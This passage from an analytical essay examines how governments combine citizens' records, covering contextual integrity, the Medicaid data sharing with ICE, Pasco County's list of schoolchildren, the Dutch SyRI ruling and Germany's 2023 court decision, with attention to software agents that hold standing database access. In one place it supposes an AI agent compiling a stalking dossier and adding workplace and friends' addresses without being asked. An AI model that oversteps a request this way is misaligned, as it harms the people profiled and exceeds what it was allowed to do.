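Nissenbaum's own theory, which Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, set out for lawyers, tries to supply a test. She doesn't equate privacy with secrecy. People share information all the time, and in her view they keep their privacy as long as it moves in the way that the setting leads them to expect. She calls this contextual integrity. To check it, an analyst describes a flow of information by five features and compares them with the usual ones. For Ann Marsh's new address, which the agent found in her son's school record, the comparison looks like this:

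| Feature | When she gave the address | When the agent retrieves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Ann Marsh, as a parent | Ann Marsh, as a tenant under suspicion |
| Sender | Ann Marsh | The school |
| Recipient | The school office | A housing investigator |
| Type of information | Home address | Home address |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it passes) | She gives it so that staff can reach her | The investigator takes it without telling her |

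A rule based only on whether addresses are sensitive would make no distinction here, because the type of information is the only thing that hasn't changed.

A broken norm counts against a flow of information but does not settle whether the flow is justified. The analyst then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider values such as political freedom, and the purposes of the setting. In Nissenbaum's medical example, patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors, keep changing doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. By the same reasoning, passing on reports of an infectious disease may be justified even against the patient's interests, because it serves the aims of health care.

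This test distinguishes between cases that all count as aggregation. The free school meals match also sends records to a new recipient, but it helps schools feed children, and families can decline. The search for Ann Marsh gives parents a reason to lie to the school about where they live.

The weak point of contextual integrity is its starting assumption that existing norms deserve respect. Nissenbaum accepts that some of them may simply suit the powerful. Benefit claimants have long had to tell officials about their partners and savings, so a test based on settled expectations protects them least. If agencies share records for ten years without much protest, that sharing could become the norm too. Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, predicts that judges who applied the theory would tend to favour companies over individuals, because its many open questions give an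 advantage to the side with more money and court experience. He was writing about business, but governments have the same advantages.

The five features also leave out what the recipient does with the information, so checking them would not reveal that an agent had combined two databases it is allowed to search only separately. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth feature, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

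### Power that nobody has used yet

Both of these accounts start from something that has happened, such as an official learning a fact or a record moving. On another view, the harm begins earlier, when the state becomes able to look. Schermer opened his thesis with Francis Bacon's idea that knowledge is power, and argued that the more anyone knows about a person or group, the better they can manage and influence that person or group. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of harm domination. In his account, people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if it never happens, as with a slave who has a kind master.

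Suppose Ann Marsh wants to complain about her housing office. The staff have never threatened her, but she knows they can open a file that mentions her wrist, her son and her former partner. She may decide to keep quiet, in which case the file has affected her even though no one has read it.

This account also explains why the objection holds even when the records are accurate. The Xinjiang platform could act on true facts about petrol and electricity. Taken alone, though, the account would apply to every working state, because they all have power over their citizens. A government that knows too little to find a child like Victoria Climbié also fails people. The objection must therefore be to power without control, where officials need give no reasons and the person can neither see the file nor answer it. Solove reaches much the same conclusion, since he thinks the issue is often what oversight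 officials should face when they gather information, and less often whether they should gather it at all.

### "I've got nothing to hide"

The usual reply is that honest people have nothing to fear. When people mean only that they don't mind being searched themselves, this is easy to mock, and one reader of Solove's blog suggested asking them whether they have curtains. Solove thought the argument deserved a stronger version. In that version, a records search reveals a few particular facts to a few officials, or only to a computer. Most of those facts would not embarrass a law-abiding person. Lawbreakers have more to lose, but they have no right to conceal what they did. Preventing a terrorist attack therefore outweighs whatever small privacy interest remains.

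The American judge Richard Posner compared people who want to conceal discreditable facts about themselves with sellers who hide defects in their goods. The comparison fits a benefit cheat fairly well, but not Ann Marsh, who has done nothing wrong and has an excellent reason to hide her address.

Solove's main answer to the nothing-to-hide argument is that it treats privacy as only secrecy. He compares the problem to Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court uses a man's information to decide his fate and won't let him find out how. Having nothing to hide also gives people little protection against predictions, since nobody can disprove something they haven't done yet. And the argument weighs one person's embarrassment against everybody's safety, when the public also has an interest in privacy. Solove grants that aggregation is not much of a problem for a person who truly has nothing to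 hide, though there can't be many such people.

Posner also argued in 2005 that collecting and sifting data by machine cannot in itself invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He thought the machine protects privacy by keeping people from reading most of the data.

Some software searches expose less of people's records than a manual search would. The US Treasury's death check shows officials only which names matched, whereas a clerk would see far more. But this protects privacy only if the software reveals almost nothing of what it reads. An agent that writes a dossier reads the records so that a person can read the result. Even a search that returns only a name determines whom officials will look at next. And someone deciding whether to see a doctor cannot know whether a program or a person will later go through the records.

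### Do people stay away?

Solove admitted that it is often very hard to show that surveillance has deterred anybody. Researchers have since tried to measure this deterrence in several ways, all imperfect.

Jonathon Penney (2016) counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 leaks about American internet surveillance. Views fell by nearly 30%, although reading the articles was lawful. But news events also drive traffic to such pages, and skipping an article does less harm than missing a medical appointment.

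Israel Agaku and colleagues (2014) found that about 12% of the 3,959 adults in an American survey had at some time kept information from a health professional because of security concerns. This supports Nissenbaum's argument about patients who lie. But the survey relied on respondents' memories, and they may have been more worried about hackers than about the government.

Sarah Brayne (2014) used two surveys, of about 15,000 and 9,000 young Americans, to compare people who had been in contact with the police or courts with people who had not. Those who had were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, schools and formal employers, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or civic groups, which suggests that they were avoiding records rather than people in general. However, the two groups also differed in many other ways, and some people may have stayed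 away from hospitals because they had no insurance.

The closest evidence on joined government records comes from Secure Communities, an American programme that began in 2008 and passed the fingerprints of people arrested by local police to the immigration authorities. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang (2018) compared counties that joined at different times. They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to take up food stamps, particularly in households that also included non-citizens. The government can't deport citizens, so they were probably afraid for relatives. But the programme also led to many deportations, and the study doesn't show how much of the fear was of those and how much was of the data sharing itself.

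Thomas Dee and Mark Murphy (2020) found that the number of Hispanic pupils fell by about 10% within two years where local police had formed partnerships with ICE. Some of these children will have moved away with their families rather than staying home from school. The partnerships also gave police new powers as well as a link to ICE.

Some people therefore seem likely to avoid services when they fear where their records will go, especially if they or their relatives risk arrest or deportation. Most other people probably carry on as before, as Solove expected. None of these studies measured what happens when an agency starts to use a software agent.

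### Officers who search for themselves

In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after getting her address from a motor vehicle department's record. The address was correct.

Some people who misuse such records work for the state. In April 2026 two campaign groups, Rights & Security International and Privacy International, published a study of more than 130 federal lawsuits over American police use of databases. Privacy International's *Dangerous data* reports that many of the cases involved inaccurate records, but the harm in others did not depend on any error. Police and other government employees secretly looked up the driving licence record of Alix Kendall, a television presenter in Minnesota, nearly 4,000 times. In South Carolina, a jury awarded $500,000 in the case of a woman who said that an officer had looked up her background and sexually assaulted her.

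The parties often disputed the facts, and judges dismissed many of the cases because the officers had qualified immunity, which protects officials from many civil rights claims. Lawsuits also can't show how common misuse is, since most people never learn that someone has looked them up.

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over licence-plate cameras, has counted cases in which officers allegedly used the cameras to follow partners, former partners or strangers. It had found at least 14 by April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. Its list, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), had about 90 by November. Many are still allegations, but nearly all the officers faced criminal charges and lost their jobs. One officer in Texas allegedly searched more than 10,000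 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew. A woman in Massachusetts, who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer, discovered from a public website that he had been searching for her.

The growth from 14 to 90 doesn't show that misuse increased sixfold in seven months. Reporters and residents had started to look for it. *The Washington Post* also investigated, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *How Rogue Officers Turned a Nationwide Camera Network into a Tool*, gives its total as at least 50 officers charged or accused. Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, reports that 57 of the 170 incidents then in the institute's wider database came from Georgia, which probably says more about where people checked than about Georgia's officers. (That database, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), also includes camera errors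 and later reached 279 incidents.)

These numbers are tiny compared with the number of searches, which averaged 15,000 a day on San Jose's plate database alone in late 2025. But police departments' own checks uncovered only a few of the stalking cases, so the true number is unknown and almost certainly higher.

A Florida sheriff's deputy compiled something close to a dossier on a woman he had met while working security on a television set. He looked her up in the state's driver database and in criminal records systems, then put her plate on a list that would alert him when a camera saw her car. Sixteen days after they met, he pulled her over. He had to know which systems to use and go through them one by one. An agent with the same access could do this from one request, and might add her workplace and her friends' addresses without being asked.

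### Why poorer people have thicker files

Officials can only join records that exist, and the state has far more of them on some people than on others. A family that rents from the council, claims benefits and sees a publicly funded drug counsellor leaves a record at each office. A richer family can buy a house and pay for a therapist, a nanny and a private clinic, and little of that reaches a welfare database. Virginia Eubanks made this argument in *Automating Inequality* (2018) about Allegheny County, whose child-abuse risk score draws heavily on records of public services. Poorer people can seldom refuse to supply the data, because an applicant who won't answer the questions doesn't get the money. (Tax records are the main exception, since richer people tend to have more of them.)

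A person with many records is more likely to look suspicious than a person with few, even if they behave in the same way. Suppose each accurate record has a 2% chance of looking odd to an investigator, perhaps because it shows a missed appointment or a gap between two addresses. If these chances are independent, someone with five records has about a 10% chance of at least one oddity, and someone with 40 records has about a 55% chance. An investigation then adds another record, even if it finds nothing.

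### Who becomes worth investigating

An agency that wants value for money investigates a person only if the chance of finding something, multiplied by the value of the finding, exceeds the cost of looking. Suppose that discovering a fraud is worth $2,000 on average, and that an investigator needs one day, at $400, to compile a full file. The agency would then investigate only people with more than a 20% chance of being fraudsters. If a software agent can compile the file for $3, about what Chen and colleagues paid for a profile from the public web, the threshold falls to 0.15%.

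In the earlier screening example, 0.5% of a million people were committing fraud. Compiling files on all million people by hand would cost $400 million and recover at most $10 million, so no sensible agency would do it. With the agent it costs $3 million, and the agency comes out $7 million ahead if the files reveal every fraud and following up the cases costs nothing. The agency also ends up with files on 995,000 people who were not committing fraud.

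The gain works out to about $7 for each of those people. Having a file might harm an innocent person by more than that, through worry, exposure to a curious officer, or benefits that they no longer dare to claim. If the average harm is above $7, the programme does more harm than good, but the agency's accounts will still show a profit.

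## How do records given for one purpose come to serve another?

Governments would avoid much of this harm if they used records only for the purposes for which they collected them, as the principle of purpose limitation requires. That principle usually fails through function creep, which the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

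Function creep occurs when a system starts to do a different kind of job, few people notice the change as it happens, and there are good grounds for arguing about it. A tax office that buys faster computers is not an example, because its job stays the same. A parliament's decision to let the police read tax files doesn't count either if it follows an open debate and vote, even if the decision is a mistake. Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but that nobody had written a paper on the concept or on why critics say "creep" rather than "innovation". He argues that critics use the word to mean that an apparently small extension is really a change in kind, and that people should have had a chance to debate it.

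In his AI Now Institute essay *Function Creep*, Arif Kornweitz objects that the term "function creep" makes new uses of a system sound like accidents. He argues that designers build algorithmic systems to serve many functions, so taking on new ones is how these systems normally work. He gives the example of a system that controls which workers may enter a company's grounds, which the company can later use to track attendance or check whether people are wearing masks.

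### Routes to a new purpose

A record can come to serve a new purpose in at least five ways. Suppose the school that Ann Marsh's son attends has her new address, and the housing office wants it.

| Route | How the address reaches a housing investigation |
| --- | --- |
| A broad legal clause | A law lets schools share data "to prevent crime", and a lawyer decides that this includes tenancy fraud |
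| A new agreement | The education and housing departments sign a data-sharing agreement |
| A wider user group | The council gives housing staff accounts on a system built for teachers |
| A new query on old data | Staff who could always see both files search for parents whose two addresses differ |
| A copy that outlives its permission | The agreement ends, but a spreadsheet of addresses stays on somebody's laptop |

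An agreement is the easiest of these for outsiders to discover, because two offices have to sign a document. A new query may leave only a line in an audit log, which records who searched which data, when and for what stated reason.

Records can also come to serve another purpose when private companies are among those given access. England's Department for Education gave a company access as a training provider to a database of young people's qualifications, and the company used it to help gambling firms check their customers' ages. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, reprimanded the department in 2022.

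### Medicaid and ICE

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States run it and send their records to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Immigrants without legal status can't enrol in federal Medicaid, but the files include many of them anyway. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) explains that emergency Medicaid pays hospitals to treat them, and that some states insure them with state money.

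For years the government promised not to use Medicaid records to find people. ICE had followed that policy since at least 2013, and the agencies had publicised it to patients. According to *ICE Access to Medicaid Data Compromises More Than Privacy*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, other agencies could historically get the data only to run a federal health programme or to investigate waste, fraud or abuse in it.

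On 10 June 2025, HHS officials instructed the Medicaid agency to hand over data, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. States led by California sued on 1 July. On 9 July the Medicaid agency and ICE signed an agreement giving ICE direct access to two databases with records on more than 78 million people. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* notes that this followed objections inside the government.

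Under the agreement, ICE would receive "identity and location information on aliens identified by ICE", as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. DHS said publicly that the aim was to keep people who were in the country illegally from receiving Medicaid benefits. POGO calls that explanation false, and it is hard to reconcile with the agreement's text. 404 Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued to get a copy of the agreement.

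*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 12 August 2025) stopped the sharing of Medicaid data with immigration officials for the states that had sued. Judge Vince Chhabria found nothing "categorically unlawful" about immigration officials getting data from other agencies, but he found that the agencies had probably erred by breaking a long-standing promise without a reasoned decision. They had not considered how the change would affect Medicaid or whether sharing only addresses would be enough, and they had not told the states.

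The agencies took about three months to fix this. Bloomberg Government's *HHS Details Intent to Share Medicaid Data With ICE Officials* (2025) reported HHS's official notice of the new policy on 21 November. On 29 December, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main part of the policy go ahead. The judge relied on a statutory clause that Congress wrote in 1952, 13 years before it created Medicaid. Under that clause, "any information in any records kept by any" federal agency about the identity and location of aliens "shall be made available" to DHS on request.

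ICE had decided to give "little to no weight" to the interests of unlawfully present patients who had relied on its promise. The judge called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces", but held that their reasoning met a very lenient legal standard. Under this approach, an agency can break a promise to patients as long as it explains why.

He let HHS share only citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, and only for people not lawfully living in the United States. He blocked everything else because the policies were "totally unclear". The government had told him at a hearing that ICE could not get citizens' information, but then wrote in a brief that the policy did not rule this out.

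The Medicaid agency broke the limits nine days later. On 7 January 2026 it sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. It also sent a file on refugees in Minnesota that included American citizens.

The states spent the next months trying to find out what ICE had received. State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) is the states' account, but it quotes the government's replies at length. On 6 February, government lawyers wrote that even a green card did not completely settle whether someone was legally present. On 20 February, they wrote that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the borderline cases and had not put the data into any system officers use. On 13 March, they repeated that the data were outside ICE's enforcement databases. Just before the states returned to court on 26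 March, the government lawyers offered to delete what ICE had received since the December order.

Adlin (2026), in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*, reported that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to temporarily stop using data from the 22 states that had sued. In late May, after officials had admitted to the January transfers, the judge ordered a temporary pause in the sharing.

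The government made more admissions in July, which NPR reported. The Medicaid agency had accidentally sent ICE the file on millions of people again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted it and said nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a broader search found half a dozen users still had copies of the January version. ICE had also given the data to Palantir, which runs the ELITE app. When the states asked how officials had made sure contractors deleted the file, the government answered that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and the file was now gone from the chat. That doesn't show what happened to any copy Palantir had downloaded. An ICE section chief conceded it was technically difficult to say that the agency had found "every possible variation of the file".

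ICE's assurances in February and March may still have been literally true, because they were about enforcement databases, and a file can be on six employees' computers without being in any of those databases. But a patient whose address is in the file needs to know where all the copies are, and ICE itself seems not to have known.

The judge had planned an August hearing to clarify which immigrants his order covered, and the Justice Department had asked him to give ICE access to data on potentially everyone without a permanent status. On 3 September he ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He doubted that ICE should get data on people with temporary permission to stay, such as those who arrived as children and are protected under the DACA programme. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits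 On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the exact scope, so the limits were still not fully settled 15 months after the first transfer.

The federal government has told patients little about this. After the December ruling, the California Department of Health Care Services, whose programme covers more than 14 million people, told patients that the federal government had not explained how it would apply the order. In April 2026 the National Health Law Program (2026), a legal advocacy group, went to court to obtain records of what HHS had shared or planned to share.

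The case does not fit Koops's definition well. The change was "imperceptible" only to outsiders, and the judge called it a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal", which describes a sudden change rather than a gradual one. In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, EFF lawyers Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) call it unlawful, along with DOGE's access to federal records and the use of joined data to purge voter rolls. The December ruling supports them on the wider sharing but not on the sharing of basic facts about people without legal status. The judge thought Congress "could not have made a clearer statement" on that point.

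Other courts have reached mixed results on similar transfers. In June 2026 a judge temporarily stopped Tennessee from giving immigration authorities information on hundreds of sick and disabled children in a health programme (ABC News, *Judge blocks Tennessee from reporting sick children to immigration authorities, for now*, 2026). In New York, a federal judge refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' data with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). In November a judge ordered New York City to comply with a federal subpoena about residents of a homeless shelter in the Bronx (Scripps News, *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC*, 2026). An agency that uses a subpoena doesn't need the record holder's agreement.

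### A sheriff's list of schoolchildren

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office kept a list of schoolchildren it thought might become criminals. The *Tampa Bay Times* revealed the list in November 2020, when it had about 420 names. Low grades, absences and discipline reports counted against a child, as did suffering abuse or seeing violence at home.

The sheriff's office already had access to these facts. The school district ran an early warning system to spot pupils who might drop out, and deputies stationed in schools could see it. The office could also open the state's child-welfare files because it investigated child abuse in the county. Its analysts combined these records with police records and used them for a new purpose.

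The sheriff's office approved this use itself. The schools superintendent told the newspaper he hadn't known about it, and the office did not tell the children or their parents. The office defended the list as a way for deputies in schools to offer mentoring and support. Some deputies may have used it that way, but a school counsellor could have offered the same help without a police list. The office's manual also described some children as destined for a life of crime.

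A newspaper's reporting on the sheriff's use of pupils' data led the US Department of Education to open an investigation in 2021, and the school district and the sheriff rewrote their agreement to reduce deputies' access to the data. The Institute for Justice separately sued over the sheriff's wider predictive programme, in which deputies repeatedly turned up at the homes of people they had marked as likely offenders. In a settlement in late 2024, the sheriff's office admitted violating the plaintiffs' constitutional rights and agreed not to restart that programme. No internal check seems to have caught any of this in the years before the newspaper reported it.

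### England's National Pupil Database

English schools send the Department for Education a census of their pupils every term for the National Pupil Database. The census has included names since 2002, when the government told Parliament that it would use the database only for statistics.

In June 2015 the department signed an agreement with the Home Office, which enforces immigration law. The agreement let the Home Office request the details of up to 1,500 people a month, mainly to find addresses for families it had lost track of. One stated aim was to create a "hostile environment" for people who abused immigration control. A minister told Parliament that the Home Office asked about 2,462 people between July 2015 and September 2016, and that the department found records for 520 of them.

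Officials in the two departments approved the agreement without a vote in Parliament and did not tell parents. It became public only in December 2016, after campaigners and journalists had pressed for it. By then the school census had also begun asking for each child's nationality and country of birth. An early version of the agreement provided for the Home Office to receive those answers too, and the departments removed that part only in October 2016, after the first protests.

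Campaigners told parents not to answer the nationality questions, and the boycott led the department to drop them in 2018. But the Home Office continued to request and receive addresses. In 2019 the ICO upheld a complaint about the database, finding that many parents and pupils didn't know it existed or didn't understand what the department did with it.

### Reuse that people expect

Governments can fairly argue that much reuse of records is harmless or even beneficial. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill showed how deadly smoking is by asking British doctors about their smoking habits and later checking their death certificates, which had been filled in for other purposes. A strict ban on using records for new purposes would have blocked this research. It would also stop a pension fund from checking the death register and make parents fill in a separate form for free school meals.

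European law therefore has a test for whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lists five factors to consider. The GDPR doesn't apply in Florida, but applying its factors shows a fairly clear difference between Pasco's use of school records and the American school-meals match.

| Factor | Free school meals | Pasco's list |
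| --- | --- | --- |
| Link between the two purposes | Close, since both programmes feed children from poor families | Weak, since one keeps pupils in school and the other predicts crime |
| Setting in which people gave the data | Families applied for help with food | Children attended school, or an adult reported abuse |
| Nature of the data | Being on a list for food stamps | Grades, absences and histories of abuse |
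| Possible consequences | A free lunch | Attention from the police |
| Safeguards | Schools get one fact, and families can decline | Parents couldn't object to a list they didn't know about |

The Medicaid transfers are harder to classify. The purposes have almost nothing in common, people gave the data to get medical care, and the likely consequence is deportation. These factors count heavily against calling the use compatible, although the December order limited ICE to receiving a few basic facts. A supporter could answer that the government is entitled to know where people are living unlawfully, and that immigrants already have a legal duty to report their addresses. That is a reason to override the promise to patients, but it doesn't show that they expected their data to be used this way.

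The GDPR's compatibility test has three weaknesses. It doesn't specify how much weight each factor carries, so two careful lawyers can disagree. The agency that wants the data usually applies the test itself. And the test doesn't apply if the person consents to the new use, or if a law permits it and that law is necessary and proportionate for certain public aims. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by listing purposes that automatically count as compatible, including detecting crime, protecting vulnerable people and assessing tax.

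A rougher test is whether the agency could have collected the data if it had announced the new purpose from the start. The reaction to the nationality questions suggests that the Department for Education could not. This test is too strict for fraud checks, because people committing fraud would not volunteer the evidence. Still, people who apply for a benefit generally expect someone to check that they qualify, but don't expect the same form to lead to an arrest over something else.

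### When a new purpose is only an instruction

There is no evidence that a software agent took part in any of these three cases. People had to sign agreements, extract files and write new searches, and each step gave somebody a chance to refuse or leave evidence. For example, the states could ask about the file of 7 January because a dated file existed.

Suppose a new use of data needs the help of five people, such as a lawyer and a database administrator at each of two agencies, plus a programmer. If each independently has a 20% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 67%. If one official can do it alone, the same assumption gives a 20% chance of an objection, and the real chance is probably lower because that official wants the answer.

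An agent with standing access, meaning permanent permission to query several databases, makes it easy for officials to use records for a new purpose. In a fixed matching program, the purpose is part of the code, so a program that finds children for free school meals can't search for parents who have moved. Changing its purpose means paying somebody to write another program. An agent's purpose is set mostly by the text of the request. A caseworker can ask it which families are missing out on free meals, and the next day an investigator can ask the same agent, with the same permissions, which of those families have an undeclared lodger. The second request takes about as much effort as the first and needs no new agreement, programmer or bulk transfer.

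Compatibility tests are less effective when an agent has standing access to records. Agencies normally apply these tests when they set up a new transfer, but with standing access the transfer has already been approved, so nothing prompts them to test again. Each answer the agent gives can also become a new copy of the data it contains. ICE struggled to find every version of one large file, and finding every saved dossier that contains a single address from it would be even harder.

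Koops's definition of function creep is also hard to apply here, because it depends on a system having a "proper activity" to depart from. If an agency approves an agent "to support casework", almost any request about a person fits, and the agency can say that nothing has changed. Function creep would be visible only if the approval named the questions officials may ask as well as the databases the agent may open.

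## When is such a search proportionate?

A search can serve a compatible purpose and still be unlawful in Europe. When officials read someone's records they interfere with that person's right to private life, and European courts, like many constitutional courts elsewhere, then ask whether the interference is proportionate. The right comes from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including Britain, from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and from national constitutions. The wording varies, but judges ask roughly five questions, in this order:

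1. Does a clear, public law allow the search, so that people can foresee when officials may use it?
2. Does the search serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or protecting public money?
3. Is it suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim?
4. Is it necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well?
5. Does it strike a fair balance between what the public gains and what the people affected lose?

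A search that fails any one of these tests is unlawful, but the middle three rarely stop a data system. Fighting fraud or crime is always a legitimate aim, and a search is suitable if it helps at all. The necessity test compares a search only with methods that work equally well, and a search of ten databases will nearly always find something that a search of two would miss. So judges tend to decide these cases on the fair balance.

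### SyRI and its secret model

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service could form a partnership and ask the social affairs minister to run their combined records through it. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, education, pensions, debts, fines, permits and benefits.

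A separate foundation first replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with codes, then compared the records with a risk model. Each warning sign added points to a person's score, and rarer signs added more. One sign was claiming social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. Anyone who scored above a cutoff became a potential hit. The foundation restored the identities behind the hits and passed them to government analysts, who decided whom to name in a "risk report". Officials could use a report for up to two years, and the police could ask for it.

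SyRI had codes, deletion deadlines and human review, and was designed more carefully than many of the systems described so far. But in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court declared that the rules on SyRI had no binding effect because they did not strike the fair balance that Article 8 requires.

The judges did not decide whether SyRI had a clear legal basis, and they readily accepted its aim of combating fraud. The State estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and nobody disputed the figures. The campaign groups that sued argued that SyRI's projects had found nothing useful. The court replied that a government does not have to establish beforehand how well such an instrument works.

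The State's secrecy counted most against it on the last question. It refused to disclose the model or its warning signs, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid them. It told the court that the model was a simple decision tree, but the court said it could not check this. People named in a report could not defend themselves because no official had to tell them about it. Agencies had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, so the judges saw a risk that it linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. They found that nobody outside could tell whether it did, and the analysts' review did not solve this because how they made their final selection was also secret.

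The other main fault was the amount of data SyRI could use. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that was excluded. Each agency had to judge whether its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent body looked at all the files together. This is the aggregation problem, because several agencies can each approve a harmless file without anyone approving the combined dossier. The State had also done only one impact assessment, for the law as a whole and before the GDPR applied. The court could not see why the State had not done one for each project, since there had been only five.

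The judgment is narrower than is often assumed. The court accepted that risk profiles can be lawful, and it distinguished the case from earlier Dutch cases in which agencies had exchanged a limited set of data on objective criteria. It left in place the agencies' general power to share records and refused to order the State to publish the model. The government did not appeal. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a wider law, which opponents call "Super SyRI", that lets the police, tax officials, municipalities and others combine records in four named partnerships.

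### The German scale

The Hague court explained why one law failed, but gave little guidance on how much data is too much. Germany's highest court gave more in February 2023, when it ruled on police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse were using their platform thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used the power.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the judges accepted that the laws served a legitimate aim. They also found the laws suitable and necessary, since automated analysis can produce leads that no less intrusive method would produce equally well. The outcome therefore depended on whether that aim justified the intrusion on privacy, which the judges examined in two stages.

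They first looked at where the data came from. Roughly, police may use data for a new purpose if they would have been allowed to collect the same data anew for that purpose. This resembles the rough test for new purposes in the previous section, but here it is legally binding.

The court treated the second stage, the analysis itself, as a separate interference because joining old records creates new knowledge and can produce something close to a full profile of a person. The interference becomes more serious as the data grow broader, the method more complex, errors and discrimination more likely, and the links the software makes harder to retrace. The police need a stronger reason for a more serious interference.

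| How intrusive the analysis is | What the police must be protecting | How concrete the danger must be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe, because the law barely limits the data or the methods | Life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight | An identifiable danger |
| Less severe, because the law limits both | Interests of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
| Less severe, because the law limits both | Life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight | Something less may be enough |
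| Slight, because it reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand | Whatever the rules on purpose allow | Those rules alone may be enough |

An identifiable danger means that facts already point to a particular kind of harm, even if the police can't yet say when or how it will happen. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg belonged in the top row, but they allowed analysis as a precaution, even without such a danger. They did not separate suspects from witnesses and bystanders. They also permitted data mining, self-learning systems and open-ended searches, so police could build profiles of people and whole groups "with just one click".

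One defence was that software able to do all this did not yet exist. The court answered that judges must assess what a law permits, whatever the current software can do. The Hague court had reasoned similarly when it noted that the SyRI rules allowed machine learning, though nobody was using it yet. A parliament may pass a law on "automated analysis" with a search tool in mind, and a supplier may later replace that tool with an agent. Under the German approach, the law must already be adequate for an agent when it takes effect.

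The bottom row covers only what officers could *realistically* find by hand. An agent that fetches the four files a detective would have fetched anyway could fall there, but no police force would realistically spend days searching records on every resident of a district. On this reading, the effort of searching by hand, which Schermer saw as an accidental safeguard, becomes a legal one, since police may use software to save work they would have done but need a stronger justification to use it for work they never would have done.

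The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse's continue under conditions until the end of September 2023. Officers could use it only if they had facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. They had to write down their reasons in each case and leave out data from bugged homes, phone taps and informants.

### What German lawmakers did next

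*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) reports that the ruling led to a wave of new laws in the German states and at federal level. Bäuerle places the ruling in a series of almost three dozen decisions on the security agencies' information powers. In these, as in 2023, the court told lawmakers to make the tool proportionate instead of rejecting it altogether. Two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties group, filed one in July 2025 against Bavaria's law, partly over whether the law is clear and specific enough.

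Lawyers who have studied the new laws are mostly critical of them. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the court showed lawmakers in detail how to make analysis less intrusive, above all by limiting which databases go into it, and find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of this guidance. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, goes further, arguing that the harm begins before anyone runs a search. To prepare for analysis, police merge data on suspects, victims, witnesses and uninvolved people into one permanent pool. The laws set no time limits for this pool and no threshold for adding someone's data to it, and Botta considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone.

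If Botta is right, the choice between a warehouse and a federated model has legal consequences. An agent that queries separate databases only when there is a reason would avoid creating a permanent pool of data, but the objections to the dossier it then writes would remain. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court found that automated police analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data is processed, but it left open how serious it is merely to keep the data ready for analysis.

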